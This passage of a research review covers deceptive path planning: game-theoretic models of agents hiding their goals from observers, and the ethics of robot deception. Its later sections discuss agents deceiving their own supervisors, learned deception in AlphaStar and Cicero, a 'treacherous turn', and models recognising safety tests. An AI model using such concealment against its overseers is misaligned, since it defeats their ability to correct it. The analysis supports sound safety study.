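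A perfect Bayesian equilibrium adds two conditions for games that unfold over time. Each player must choose the best action at every stage, given its current beliefs. The observer's beliefs must also follow, by Bayes' rule, from what it has seen and the strategy the agent actually uses. A naive observer does not meet this second condition, because it assumes that the agent is efficient. If convoys to two destinations always set out along the same road, an observer who sees a convoy on that road should learn nothing about its destination, even if the road is a detour for one of the destinations.

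No agent can systematically mislead an observer with beliefs of this kind, because when the observer gives a goal a probability of 0.6, that goal is the real one 60% of the time. The agent can still withhold information, and the question is how much it gains by doing so.

### A defender who commits resources step by step

Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach*, analyze a game between an attacker (the agent) and a defender (the observer) on any road map with two candidate goals. The real goal is chosen at random with probabilities that both sides know, but only the attacker learns the result. Each time the attacker travels along a stretch of road, the defender sees the move and permanently commits resources to one of the goals, one unit for each unit of distance. The attacker tries to minimize the total resources at its real goal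 when it arrives, and the defender tries to maximize them.

If the defender knew the real goal, it would put all its resources there. The attacker would take the shortest path, and its objective value would be the distance to the goal. A feint gives the defender more time to build up resources, so it helps the attacker only if enough of them go to the wrong place. As in Ornik and Topcu's model, the attacker needs no separate measure of deceptiveness.

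Some of the same researchers had analysed a similar game in 2023, but only on a grid without obstacles and with a defender who prepared for the worst case.

### The defender's progress rule

The defender's equilibrium strategy is simple. It keeps track of c, the shortest distance to the likelier goal that the attacker has reached so far. When the attacker travels a stretch of length w, the defender guards the likelier goal with probability

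(c before the move − c after the move) / w

and otherwise guards the less expected goal. Only new progress counts. An attacker who retreats from the likelier goal and comes back makes no new progress until it gets closer than ever before.

On the grid from the first section, every step has length 1, so the probability is always 1 or 0. Goal A is two squares west and four north of the start, and B is four east and six north. Suppose the prior probability is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

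| Route | Real goal | Steps | Resources at A | Resources at B | Attacker's cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 north, 2 west | A | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 east, 4 north, 6 west | A | 14 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 east, 6 north | B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 north, 4 east, 2 north | B | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 west, 4 north, 5 east, 2 north | B | 12 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

The 14-step route to A is the feint for which the naive cost formula gave A a probability of 0.0003 at the turn. It doesn't help the attacker against the progress rule. The attacker starts 6 units from A and must eventually cover that whole distance, and the defender places one unit of resources at A for each unit of new progress. Rostobaya and colleagues prove that an attacker heading for the likelier goal faces at least as many units of resources there as its starting distance from that goal, whatever route it takes. The detour doesn't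 hurt the attacker either, because the defender guards B in the meantime.

An attacker bound for B can do better, because every step that also makes new progress towards A sends resources to the wrong goal. If n is the place where it comes closest to A, the lowest cost it can achieve is

optc(s, n) + optc(n, A) + optc(n, B) − optc(s, A)

The first and third terms are the length of the journey, and the other two subtract the progress made towards A. The best turning point is therefore the place with the lowest total distance from the start and both goals. On the grid, this is the square four north of the start, where the total is 4 + 2 + 6 = 12 and the cost is 12 − 6 = 6. An attacker that goes one square further towards A before turning has a cost of 7.

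If attackers take the two routes that begin with four steps north, their average cost is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 6 = 6. If the defender knew the goal, it would be 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6. Hiding the goal therefore lowers the average cost by 21%, which Rostobaya and colleagues call the value of information. The entire reduction comes from the attacker with the less likely goal, whose cost falls from 10 to 6.

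### Bluffing at the right rate

On the open grid, the attacker doesn't need to randomize. Both kinds of attacker start with four steps north, so the defender still thinks A is more likely and does best to guard it until the routes separate. On other maps, the attacker must bluff some of the time.

Suppose a direct road of length 10 leads from the start to A. Another road, of length 6, leads to a junction that is 7 from A and 3 from B. The prior probabilities are again 0.6 and 0.4. An attacker that drives to the junction gets 3 closer to A over a distance of 6, so the defender guards A with probability 0.5 and each goal receives 3 units on average. If the attacker goes on to A, another 7 units bring its cost to 10, the same as on the direct road. If it goes on to B, its cost is 3 + 3 = 6, although the distance from the start to B is 9.

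The defender will toss a coin only if it considers the two goals equally likely, and the attacker's strategy has to make them equally likely at the junction. Of every 100 attackers, 40 are bound for B and all of them go through the junction. The other 60 are bound for A. If 40 of these also go through the junction and 20 take the direct road, an attacker seen at the junction is equally likely to be bound for A or B. In general, an attacker bound for the likelier goal bluffs by going through the junction with a probability equal to the lower prior divided by the higher, here 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3.

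The defender could exploit any other rate of bluffing. If nobody bound for A bluffed, an attacker on the road to the junction must be bound for B, and the defender could place all 9 units at B. If everyone bound for A bluffed, A would be the better guess for an attacker on that road, and the total for those bound for A would be 6 + 7 = 13 instead of 10.

In the general solution, the attacker with the less likely goal always follows one path, its best response to the progress rule. That path can have three phases. The defender always guards the more likely goal in the first phase, may guard either goal in the middle phase, and always guards the less likely goal in the last. An attacker bound for the more likely goal follows the same path but leaves it either at the end of the first phase or, as a bluff, at the end of the middle phase. Some maps lack one or two of the phases, and on some the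 attacker cannot gain anything from deception.

In this arrangement, attackers who bluff neither gain nor lose by it, and only those with the other goal benefit. An attacker that already knows it is going to A therefore has no reason of its own to take the longer road. The strategy makes most sense for an organisation that sends vehicles to both places and sets the rule before it knows where the next one will go.

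### Comparisons with one-sided plans

Rostobaya and colleagues tested their strategies on a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles, with priors of 0.6 and 0.4 on the attacker's two possible goals. The average cost in equilibrium was 11.4. The attacker with the likelier goal had a cost of 15, equal to its plain distance, and the figures imply a cost of 6 for the attacker with the other goal.

They then replaced the defender with one that calculates probabilities by Dragan and colleagues' cost formula and always guards the leading goal. The same attacker's average cost fell by only about 3.5%, to 11. With the likelier goal, its cost was 15 on the direct path and 5 on the bluffing path, or 8.33 on average. With the other goal, its cost was 15. An attacker who knew that it faced this defender could bluff whenever it had the likelier goal and reduce its average cost to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9. The equilibrium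 strategy therefore does not take full advantage of a naive defender, although it protects the attacker from a clever one.

A larger test used 200 grids of 20 by 20 squares for each of several obstacle densities, from none to 40%. Against the equilibrium defender, ambiguous paths did worse than equilibrium paths, and exaggerated paths did worse still. With trusting viewers, Dragan and colleagues had found that exaggeration did better than ambiguity. A defender who follows the progress rule penalizes an exaggerating attacker for the time it spends going to the decoy and coming back.

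On the grid without obstacles, the naive defender did exactly as well as the equilibrium one because the two made the same choices. Adding obstacles reduced the average benefit of secrecy but made it vary more between maps. Some obstacles forced the routes apart early, and others kept them together for longer.

### When the defender does the deceiving

The progress rule works only for two goals. Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, allow any number of goals, but in their game the defender has the secret instead of the attacker. The defender knows which asset is real, and the attacker has to work it out by watching where the defender puts its resources. Pan and colleagues criticise planners that maximise a separate measure of deception for producing "deception for the sake of deception".

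Their example is a 4-by-4 grid with two assets. Asset 0 is real with probability 0.2 and asset 1 with probability 0.8. The defender scores a point for each unit it places at the real asset and loses 25 if the attacker gets there. At the first step, a defender with asset 0 to protect guards it with probability 0.71. A defender with asset 1 to protect guards asset 0 with probability 0.16. An attacker who sees the first unit go to asset 0 therefore raises its probability from 0.2 to

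(0.2 × 0.71) / (0.2 × 0.71 + 0.8 × 0.16) = 0.53

The defender then keeps guarding asset 0 whichever asset is real, so this belief does not change. At the square where the attacker has to choose a direction, either choice has an expected result of about −9.6. The defender tries to maximise uncertainty only at this square, the one place where it affects a decision.

In equilibrium the defender scores −16.68 on average, 19% better than the −20.6 it would score if everyone knew which asset was real. A defender that always guards the real asset also scores −16.68 against the equilibrium attacker, so bluffing gains nothing against that opponent. Bluffing helps because an attacker who realised that the defender was honest would identify the real asset from the first unit and push the score down to −20.6. Similarly, an attacker who always goes straight to the more likely asset does no worse against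 the equilibrium defender, but a defender who knew this could improve its score to −16.

Pan and colleagues find the equilibrium with a linear program that has variables for every possible history of the game, so in the worst case its size grows exponentially with the number of steps. The progress rule avoids this growth because it uses only the shortest distance so far.

### Observers who can block the road

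In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, Suttle, Milzman and colleagues consider an observer who can block the agent's route instead of guarding a goal. At some moment the observer places one obstacle at a location chosen from a list of candidates, and the agent then takes the shortest remaining route to its real goal.

For every goal G and every possible block i, the planner calculates J(G, i), the cost of reaching G once the block is in place. An observer with belief b chooses the block with the highest expected cost. This gives two ways to value a belief:

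- The value to the observer is max over i of Σ b(G) · J(G, i), the highest cost it expects to be able to impose.
- The value from the agent's side is J(real goal, i\*), where i\* is the block that the observer chooses. This is what the belief will actually cost the agent.

A small example shows how these values differ from the usual measures of deception. The real goal is A. With block 1, the path cost would be 20 to A and 10 to B; with block 2, it would be 12 to A and 14 to B.

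| P(A) | Expected cost, block 1 | Expected cost, block 2 | Observer chooses | Agent's cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 14 | Block 2 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 13 | 13.4 | Block 2 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 14 | 13.2 | Block 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 12 | Block 1 | 20 |

When the observer assigns A a probability of 0.4, it thinks B is more likely, so the agent's step would count as deceptive under Masters and Sardina's definition. The observer still blocks the way to A, because correctly guessing A does more damage. Once the probability of A falls below one third, the observer switches to block 2, and the agent gains nothing more by making B look more likely.

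An agent that minimises its own cost therefore exaggerates just enough to change the observer's choice. An agent that minimises the value to the observer tries to lead the observer to the belief at which the two blocks look equally good, which here is a probability of exactly one third. Suttle and colleagues see this as a form of ambiguity, although the ambiguity is about which block to choose, and the goals need not be equally probable.

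The planner uses the same pair of linear programs as Savas and colleagues. The penalty for each place is now the value of the belief the observer would have if the agent were there, and the discount factor γₐ again shrinks the penalties of places far from the start. This requires modest extra computation, since the planner calculates costs for each combination of goal and block instead of for each goal. Because every place has a positive penalty, the agent takes nearly the shortest path when γₐ is close to 1 and makes long feints when γₐ is small.

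Suttle and colleagues compared these policies with Savas and colleagues' older exaggeration and ambiguity planners, and with a conservative planner that prepares for the worst block at every step. They used two grids. On one, the older planners took the shortest path at almost every setting. On the other, they detoured because of candidate goals that the observer could not block. The conservative planner's level of caution cannot be adjusted, and its computing time can double with each additional blocking point.

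The results depended on when the observer acted. Each grid had a "critical deception window", a period when the agent's position strongly affected the observer's belief and a block strongly affected the agent's total path cost.

| Grid | Critical window | Inside the window | Outside the window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | Steps 1 to 5 | New policies beat the older planners, and matched or beat the conservative one | Older planners did better |
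| Two | Steps 19 to 30 | New policies beat exaggeration throughout and ambiguity until about step 26, and matched or beat the conservative planner | Mixed |

The new policies therefore suit an agent that expects a block inside the window. Suttle and colleagues describe the window in words but give no formula for it, so the agent cannot easily tell in advance where it begins and ends. They also value each block by its effect on a journey from the starting point, so an observer following this rule might block a road that the agent has already passed.

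The observer in this work can act, but it is still naive. Suttle and colleagues present the model as a middle ground that moves towards game theory but can still be solved with a linear program. An observer that knew about the policy could reverse it. In the example, it would learn that an agent bound for A would choose a path suggesting, with a probability of about 0.7, that its goal is B.

### A hidden defender with one decision problem

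Cates, Kulkarni and Sreedharan (2023), in *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings*, remove the game altogether by assuming that the attacker does not know a defender exists. The defender observes the attacker and is also the one who deceives. In their example, a thief walks through a showroom with automatic doors, believing that the doors open at random. A hidden defender chooses which door opens to try to steer the thief into a trap.

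Since the thief does not respond to the defender, its behaviour becomes part of the environment. Cates and colleagues model the thief as choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(κ · Q), so better actions are more likely, and a higher κ makes bad ones rarer. The defender then faces a single discounted MDP. Each state consists of the thief's position, the action the thief has just chosen and the number of interventions the defender has left. The reward is the negative of the thief's gain.

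The limit on interventions is meant to avoid making the thief suspicious. The thief compares two explanations of what it has seen. Either its map of the showroom and its beliefs about the doors are right, or it understands nothing and every position is equally likely to come next. The limit is the length of the shortest sequence of events that is more probable under the second explanation than under the first.

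This test is easy for the defender to pass. If the thief believes that one of three doors opens at random, it gives each opening a probability of 1/3. Under the alternative that anything can happen, the probability is only 1/20 in a showroom with 20 positions. The same door could therefore open a hundred times in a row and the thief would only grow more confident in its beliefs. A real thief would consider a third explanation, that someone is controlling the doors.

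On ordinary grid worlds of 4 by 4 to 9 by 9 squares, the hidden defender reduced the attacker's average return from 0.83–0.94 to 0.24–0.43. In a rock-sampling task and a puddle-avoidance task, it reduced the return to zero, so the attacker always ended up in a trap. The two largest rock-sampling problems timed out after 30 minutes. The attackers slipped with a probability of 0.5, which gave the defender many outcomes to choose from that would look like accidents.

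Cates and colleagues achieve this simplicity by assuming that the observer does not respond, which removes what makes a game difficult. Their method suits a honeypot, a fake computer system built to attract intruders, as long as the intruder believes it is real.

### An observer who learns between journeys

Cao and colleagues use a neural network as the observer, which learns from each of the agent's journeys instead of relying on a theory of how the agent behaves. The agent makes 400 journeys across a grid with five candidate goals. They used grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 squares and ran each experiment 100 times.

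The observer first trains on the paths of an honest agent. During the 400 journeys, it sees the first 40 to 60% of each path and gives every goal a probability. It then receives the complete path and the real destination, and makes one small adjustment to its network. The agent receives the observer's probabilities and can adjust its own policy.

They compared their method with four others: an honest agent, Liu and colleagues' ambiguity model, Lewis and Miller's DEAM, and a learner that adjusts its policy after every journey to lower the probability the observer assigns to the real goal. The ambiguity model worked well at first because the observer had never seen such paths. But it kept using much the same route, which the observer learned to recognise. By the last journey, the observer identified the real goal early in the path for all four methods.

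The learner failed because it was always one step late. It adjusted to the observer it had just faced, and by the next journey the observer had changed too. Cao and colleagues' method, Deceptive Meta Planning, tries to correct for this delay by working at two levels:

1. After each journey, the agent adjusts its policy. It earns a bonus that rises as the observer's probability for the real goal falls, and pays a penalty if the observer's probabilities are far from equal.
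2. After every second journey, it also changes the starting policy from which these adjustments begin, so that the adjusted policy will do better against the observer as it has become.

With this method, the observer gave the real goal a lower probability than it did with any other method throughout the 400 journeys. The agent's routes changed continually and were slightly longer. When the agent updated its starting policy after every journey instead of every second one, it did about as badly as the simple learner. Waiting too long between updates also made the results slightly worse.

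Cao and colleagues then repeated the pirate test, in which a pursuer heads for the goal that the observer rates most likely. They tested the agents and observers as trained after 50, 200 and 400 journeys, with 100 trials for each. The pirate caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but Deceptive Meta Planning had the lowest capture rate at each stage.

The test favours the agent in several ways. The agent learns what probabilities the observer assigned to each destination, which a convoy would not normally know about its enemy. The observer also adjusts only to the latest journey, so it may forget routes the agent used earlier. An enemy who kept records of past journeys and studied them all together would be harder to keep deceiving.

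The choice of destination matters even more. Cao and colleagues say in one place that the real goal changes randomly with each journey, and in another that it is set at the start of an experiment. If the goal stays the same for 400 journeys, a human observer would ignore the route and expect the agent to go where it went last time.

It is also unclear why the method works. In the theoretical analysis, the agent anticipates the observer's next adjustment using a term that describes how the agent's path will change the observer's network. The tested program uses a simpler approximation that omits such second-order terms, so its advantage may come from more varied routes rather than anticipation.

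### What equilibrium play assumes

An agent that plays an equilibrium strategy does not have to change it as the observer learns. In the junction example, a defender that recorded a thousand journeys would find that half of the vehicles at the junction were going to A and half to B, as it already believed, so it would have no habit to exploit. An agent that relies on adapting has to keep finding routes the observer has not yet understood, and the rising capture rates suggest that this gets harder.

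This durability depends on both sides knowing the map, the candidate goals, the prior probabilities and how resources turn into costs. The defender needs less of this knowledge than the attacker, because the progress rule uses only the map and the order of the priors. The rule is the same whether A has a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. If the defender wrongly treats B as the likelier goal on the open grid, the cost is 2 for an attacker bound for A and 10 for one bound for B. The average cost is then 5.2 instead of 6.

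The attacker's bluffing rate depends on the exact priors. Suppose the attacker at the junction bluffs two thirds of the time because it thinks the defender's priors are 0.6 and 0.4, when they are 0.8 and 0.2. At the junction, the defender then gives A a probability of 0.73 and guards A. The attacker's cost when it bluffs is 13 instead of 10, and its average cost for journeys to A rises to 12. Over many journeys, both sides could learn how often each destination comes up, and their priors might converge. For a single journey, the attacker would have to guess the defender's priors.

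Rostobaya and colleagues also give only the attacker a secret. In Huang and Zhu's *A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception* (2019), an evader hides which target it wants to reach and the pursuer hides how well she can manoeuvre. They found that a pursuer who updated her beliefs by Bayes' rule could largely undo the effect of a false first impression. Deceiving the evader in return could help a clumsy pursuer who posed as agile, but an agile pursuer gained nothing by posing as clumsy.

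*Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (Karabag, Milzman and Topcu, 2025) drops another assumption, that the defender sees every move. It studies a player who can use only a few sensors at a time and expects its opponent to follow the equilibrium policy. The player uses its sensors where information seems most valuable. For each state of the game, it multiplies its uncertainty about being in that state by the difference between the Q-values of its best and worst actions there, and it picks sensors to reduce the total. If the opponent behaves as expected, this limits the loss from not seeing everything.

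The opponent can do better by departing from the expected policy. In one example, a defender guards a line that an attacker wants to cross as far from the defender as possible. The defender's sensors track only the attacker's distance from the line, so the attacker can move sideways unnoticed. The readings match what the defender expected, so it has no reason to check anything else. Karabag, Milzman and Topcu prove that departures chosen in this way can only help the attacker. The advantage can last as long as the defender never measures anything that would contradict its assumptions, whereas Cao and colleagues' observer learned the real destination after every journey.

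## Deceptive planning as a tool and as a hazard

In several of the games in the last section, the agent that hides its goal is an attacker. Researchers more often introduce their work with a deceiver most readers would want to succeed, such as the VIP's convoy. The planning methods work equally well for both, so anyone judging them must consider who is being deceived and who decided that the agent should deceive.

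### What the researchers say it is for

Many of the stated uses of deceptive planning are military. Georgia Tech's 2010 press release opens with a robot that lays a false trail to escape an enemy soldier. Liu and colleagues give the example of a commander who must conceal the purpose of troop movements. Cao and colleagues consider an opponent who studies such movements over a long period, and add the civilian example of trucks carrying cash through a city. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* lists delivery and logistics in competitive environments as applications.

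Other examples are gentler. Liu and colleagues also mention a crime writer who must not give away the ending, and Kulkarni and colleagues describe a kitchen where the secret is an ingredient. Dragan and colleagues point to feints in squash, football and rugby, and to physical therapy, where a robot might trick patients into pushing harder than they think they can. Masters and Sardina cite research that found computer game characters who lie and cheat more fun to play against than honest ones.

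Masters and Sardina also remark that researchers who advocate deception sometimes prefer to call it "privacy protection", citing Keren, Gal and Karpas's 2016 paper on privacy-preserving plans as an example. Four years later, Liu and colleagues wrote that the two terms had become almost synonymous in planning. Their paper's title includes the phrase "Privacy-Preserving Planning", but when they compare their work with differential privacy, they explain that it starts from strategic deception rather than privacy as such. A grant titled *A Computational Theory of Strategic Deception* funded the work.

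"Privacy" is the right word for some of these uses. Someone who takes a roundabout way home to shake off a stalker is protecting their privacy. An army that hides where it will attack is keeping a secret, but few people would call that privacy. The word also doesn't distinguish withholding a goal from giving the observer a false belief about it, and a right to privacy might justify only the withholding.

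### Who deceives whom

The table lists the deceiver and the deceived in some of the researchers' examples, with the funding they acknowledge.

| Source | Deceiver | Deceived | Funding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Georgia Tech | A robot hiding on a battlefield | An enemy soldier | US Office of Naval Research |
| Masters and Sardina | A VIP's convoy | An assassin's controller | Australian Research Council and an Australian government scholarship |
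| Liu and colleagues | A military commander, an escort driver | Anyone watching the troops or the car | Australian Research Council |
| Rostobaya and colleagues | An attacker | A defender | US Army Research Laboratory |
| Cao and colleagues | A truck carrying cash | Possible thieves | China's National Science and Technology Major Project and the Beijing Natural Science Foundation |

The Rostobaya paper has five authors, one of whom works at the Army Research Laboratory, and it states that its views are not official policy. The funding shows which institutions took an interest in the research, but not what anyone has built with it. All the experiments described so far took place in simulations, in laboratories, on test sites or with volunteers.

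In Masters and Sardina's convoy example, a successful feint sends the assassin to the wrong place and the VIP survives. Now suppose the assassin is travelling towards one of five possible victims, while a police controller waits to send the only available bodyguard. If the map, the candidate goals and the observer's formula are the same, the planner returns the same path, and this time the bodyguard goes to the wrong house and the victim dies. Ornik and Topcu use criminals as the deceivers in their own example, in which bank robbers mislead the police.

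Researchers' terms can encourage readers to take sides. In *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, "the adversary" is the observer, who only watches. In Rostobaya and colleagues' game, the agent is "the Attacker" and the observer is "the Defender". Yet a paper about an attacker can be more useful to the observer's side than a paper about a VIP. Rostobaya and colleagues derived a rule for a guard to follow and calculated how much the guard loses by not knowing the goal. Masters and Sardina, whose example is a VIP's convoy, assume a naive observer. Their paper therefore contains much less advice for an assassin's controller, apart from the limit on how close the convoy can get to its goal before that goal becomes the most probable one.

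The convoy example also leaves out the people at the decoy destination, where a successful feint sends an assassin. The path planners described so far weigh deception against distance, time or lost reward, but not against what the observer does at the decoy. A designer who anticipated this problem could add a penalty for it or use an empty building as the decoy. Keeping several destinations equally plausible avoids directing the assassin to any one of them, but an assassin who has to guess may still go to the wrong one.

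### The case for deceptive agents

Deception can protect people who have few other defences. Someone watched by a stronger opponent may be unable to stop the surveillance or fight, but can still take a misleading route. In *Robot Betrayal*, a guide to the ethics of deceptive robots, Danaher gives the example of people who lied to the Nazi authorities about the Jews hiding in their basements. Most of us think of them as heroes. Danaher also describes the view of robot ethicists Isaac and Bridewell that a robot may deceive whenever this serves a greater good. An assassin has no right to the truth about a VIP's route, and misleading the assassin does less harm than shooting them.

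Deceiving an enemy in war is an old and widely accepted practice. Ronald Arkin, who built the hide-and-seek robots with Wagner, makes this point in Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (2018). He quotes Sun Tzu and Machiavelli in favour of it and notes that the US Army has a field manual on the subject. If a human driver may choose a route to mislead an ambush party, it is hard to see why a program may not choose the same route for the driver.

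Another advantage of these planners is that the designer controls the deception. In most of them, deception is a separate term in the objective, and the designer sets its weight. When the weight in Nichols's planner is zero, it searches for the shortest path without accounting for the observer. Anyone who inspects such a program can find the term, see which decoys it uses and calculate how much distance it adds. It is also fairly clear who chose the deception if it harms someone.

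Dragan and colleagues add that a robot able to plan deceptive movements can also avoid deceiving people by accident. Suppose that, on the grid from the first section, a delivery robot bound for A has gone three squares north and steps one square east to get round a puddle. The cost formula now gives B a probability of 0.88, so the robot has accidentally misled anyone who reasons this way. A robot with a model of the observer can calculate this in advance and go round the other side, which would give A the 0.88 probability instead.

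Chakraborti and colleagues call the ability to predict how people will interpret behaviour "dual-use", because an agent can use it to reveal its intentions or hide them. In their formal scheme, the two problems differ mainly in whether the agent minimises or maximises the number of goals that the observer still considers possible. It would therefore be difficult to ban research into one without banning research into the other. However, the benefit depends on how well the agent's model of the observer matches real people. In the study by Dragan and colleagues, many viewers were confident about the goal of a movement that the researchers' model rated as ambiguous.

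Some researchers argue that deception can also help the person deceived. Liu and colleagues write that it often does, and that this is partly why computer scientists have widened their definition of deception. Arkin's examples are a robot that calms a panicking person during a rescue and one that helps to manage patients with dementia. These cases support deceptive path planning less than the convoy does, because they involve other kinds of deception and the person deceived is in the robot's care, where most of the ethical objections apply.

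People may also judge robots differently than they judge humans. Danaher cites experiments in which participants expected robots to give more weight to consequences and less to rules, so people might accept a robot's lie for a good cause. But the experiments used dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and Danaher doubts that the results extend to close robot companions. He also points out that the results show what people expect of robots, not what people ought to expect.

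### The case for caution

The people who built the robots raised some of the earliest doubts. In the 2010 press release, Arkin said that he and Wagner had been concerned about the ethics from the beginning, and he called for a discussion of what regulations or guidelines the field might need. Eight years later, in the Technology and Society article, he wrote that researchers still had no guidelines. *Time* magazine listed the work among the 50 best inventions of 2010, while another writer thought the researchers might have made "a terrible, terrible mistake".

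Arkin asks how anyone can ensure that a robot deceives only in the setting it was designed for. The planning methods do not ensure this. Wagner and Arkin's robot checked for conflict and benefit before it deceived, but a robot working for a bank robber would pass the same check whenever the police arrived. The check identifies situations in which deception benefits the deceiver, but a deception would have to meet some further condition to be justified.

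The right condition depends on one's moral theory. Arkin notes that Kant's ethics rules out all lying, while an ethics based on consequences permits lies that do enough good. He asks whether people have a fundamental right not to be deceived by robots, and leaves the question open.

In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) consider deception from the point of view of the person deceived. They argue that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intended it to, and that such deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society, whoever benefits. They also worry that a robot's appearance and behaviour can lead people to overestimate it. By their standard, the delivery robot that stepped round the puddle did deceive onlookers, although probably without harming them. The convoy's feint might be wrong if it put people at the decoy in danger, however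 good the designer's reasons were.

One harm of deceptive planning is loss of trust. People tricked by Dragan and colleagues' robot arm trusted it less afterwards. This hardly matters when the person is an enemy, but it matters a great deal for a robot that has to work with people. Arkin warns that we may one day be unable to believe our own devices. The possibility of deception could also make honest machines harder to interpret. In Liu and colleagues' study, participants who knew that an agent might be hiding its destination tended to misread even the honest agent early in its journey.

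### Whom the agent owes the truth

Danaher provides a way to separate the convoy from more troubling cases. He distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the robot's signal is about:

- External state deception concerns the world outside the robot. For example, a medical robot might exaggerate an illness to sell an unnecessary treatment.
- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or internal state that it lacks, such as affection.
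- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or internal state that the robot does have. A robot might turn its eyes away from someone while it records them with a concealed camera.

Danaher argues that the second kind usually isn't deception at all, because behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's inner states. He considers the third kind the most serious. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes a study in which Andres Rosero of George Mason University and colleagues showed people examples of all three kinds in medical, cleaning and retail work, and found that acceptance depended on the type of lie.

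An agent that conceals its goal by its movements is hiding an internal state, so it belongs in Danaher's most serious category, hidden state deception. But he considers this kind of deception so serious because it can be a betrayal, which requires a close relationship, such as friendship or care, in which each side can expect loyalty from the other. He adds that some professional relationships, such as that between a lawyer and a client, also carry special duties of loyalty.

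The convoy's planner has no such relationship with the assassin. If it owes loyalty to anyone, it is to the VIP, and Danaher accepts that loyalty to one person sometimes involves deceiving outsiders. The same planner would betray the VIP if it hid the destination from her to benefit its manufacturer. Danaher therefore recommends asking of any deceptive robot, "whose motives do the robot's signals really serve?" This is a better test than whether the protagonist is likeable, because the answer depends on who is being deceived, even when the path is the same.

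In some work on deceptive planning, the agent deceives the person in charge of it. Liu and colleagues describe one example, *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019), in which a supervisor gives the agent a policy to follow and the agent pursues a different goal while trying to keep the supervisor from noticing. The paper also considers how the supervisor can choose instructions that make this harder. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* cites an extension to teams, in which at least one agent has to achieve a hidden objective. The mathematics of such a model is the same whether the supervisor is a hostile power that has captured a drone or the drone's rightful owner.

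A designer can require an agent to deceive only outsiders. Kulkarni and colleagues' planner already deceives an enemy but not a friend, as long as the friend has better information. An operator could have this advantage if the agent had to report its real goal over a private channel before setting out.

### Deceit that nobody asked for

AI safety researchers worry mostly about systems that learn to deceive without being instructed to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) survey examples in *AI Deception*. They define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, so they do not have to settle whether a program has beliefs or intentions of its own.

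Park and colleagues give one example that is close to deceptive path planning. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned to feint by sending troops in one direction while it prepared to attack somewhere else. Its designers rewarded it for winning, and feints helped it win. Human players use feints too, so AlphaStar wronged nobody. Park and colleagues are more troubled by Cicero, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances. Meta had tried to make Cicero largely honest, but the program still broke promises to other players.

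Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, use a stricter definition of deception, close to the common philosophical one, that requires the agent to intend to cause a false belief. They define belief and intention by how the agent's behaviour would change in different circumstances, so the definition can apply to a program without a theory of machine consciousness. A trained system could count as deceptive even if its designers never thought about deception.

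Designed and learned deception differ in practice because designers may not know about a feint that a system has learned by itself. If the designer of Savas and colleagues' planner removes the penalty for revealing the goal, the agent takes the shortest path. A learned feint has no separate term to remove. Some of the arguments for deceptive planners therefore do not apply to a system that has learned to deceive, because nobody chose the decoy, set a limit on the cost or decided whom the system might deceive.

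The games of the last section lie between these two cases. The objective of Rostobaya and colleagues' attacker did not include deception, but on some maps the attacker had to bluff. The researchers expected this because they had set up the game to study deception. Asking whether the designers and the people affected expected deception is therefore more useful than asking whether the objective includes it.

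These games also suggest that an agent is likely to benefit from unrequested concealment when the observer does not know its goal and would act against that goal if it became clear. An AI system would be in this position if it had acquired an aim that the people responsible for it would want to correct. Danaher mentions this possibility and refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which a machine masks its true intentions from people. The planning research shows that concealment can be the best strategy for an agent in that position. It does not show how often, if ever, training produces such aims, because these planners receive their goals from their designers.

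In their reports on new language models, Anthropic and OpenAI say they assess this risk partly by giving a model simulated tasks in which it could act improperly or leave something out of what it tells the user, then checking what it did. Both companies also found that their newer models showed more signs of recognising such tests, so the results are a less certain guide to behaviour in real use.

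### Separate literatures

Researchers who build deceptive planners cite robot ethics, but usually in passing. Liu and colleagues cite an article by Arkin and others on moral decision-making as an example of work on ethical implications, then turn to military theory, which they prefer for its "non-judgemental" definition of deception. Dragan and colleagues go further by relating their finding on trust to earlier warnings by Arkin, Sharkey and others, although they add that deception is human nature.

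Masters and Sardina cite Sharkey and Sharkey's earlier article on robots that care for the elderly to support the idea that deceiving people, including vulnerable ones, may be useful. Danaher cites the same article among warnings about counterfeit relationships between people and robots. A reader who knew the article only from Masters and Sardina's paper could easily miss that it raises ethical problems.

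Danaher cites Wagner and Arkin's work on robots and Bostrom's work on the risks of AI, but not Dragan and colleagues or Masters and Sardina, whose papers had been available for several years. None of the 37 works that Cao and colleagues cite in the main part of their 2026 paper is about ethics or AI safety, even though their agent learns to stay deceptive as its observer improves.

This separation hurts both groups of researchers. Planning researchers have measured how long people and programs hold false beliefs about an agent's goal, and have shown that inverse reinforcement learning can reconstruct the wrong reward from deceptive behaviour. Anyone trying to infer an AI system's goals from its behaviour needs to know about these failures. Safety researchers have studied systems that deceive their own operators, which the designer of a deceptive convoy should rule out before deploying it.
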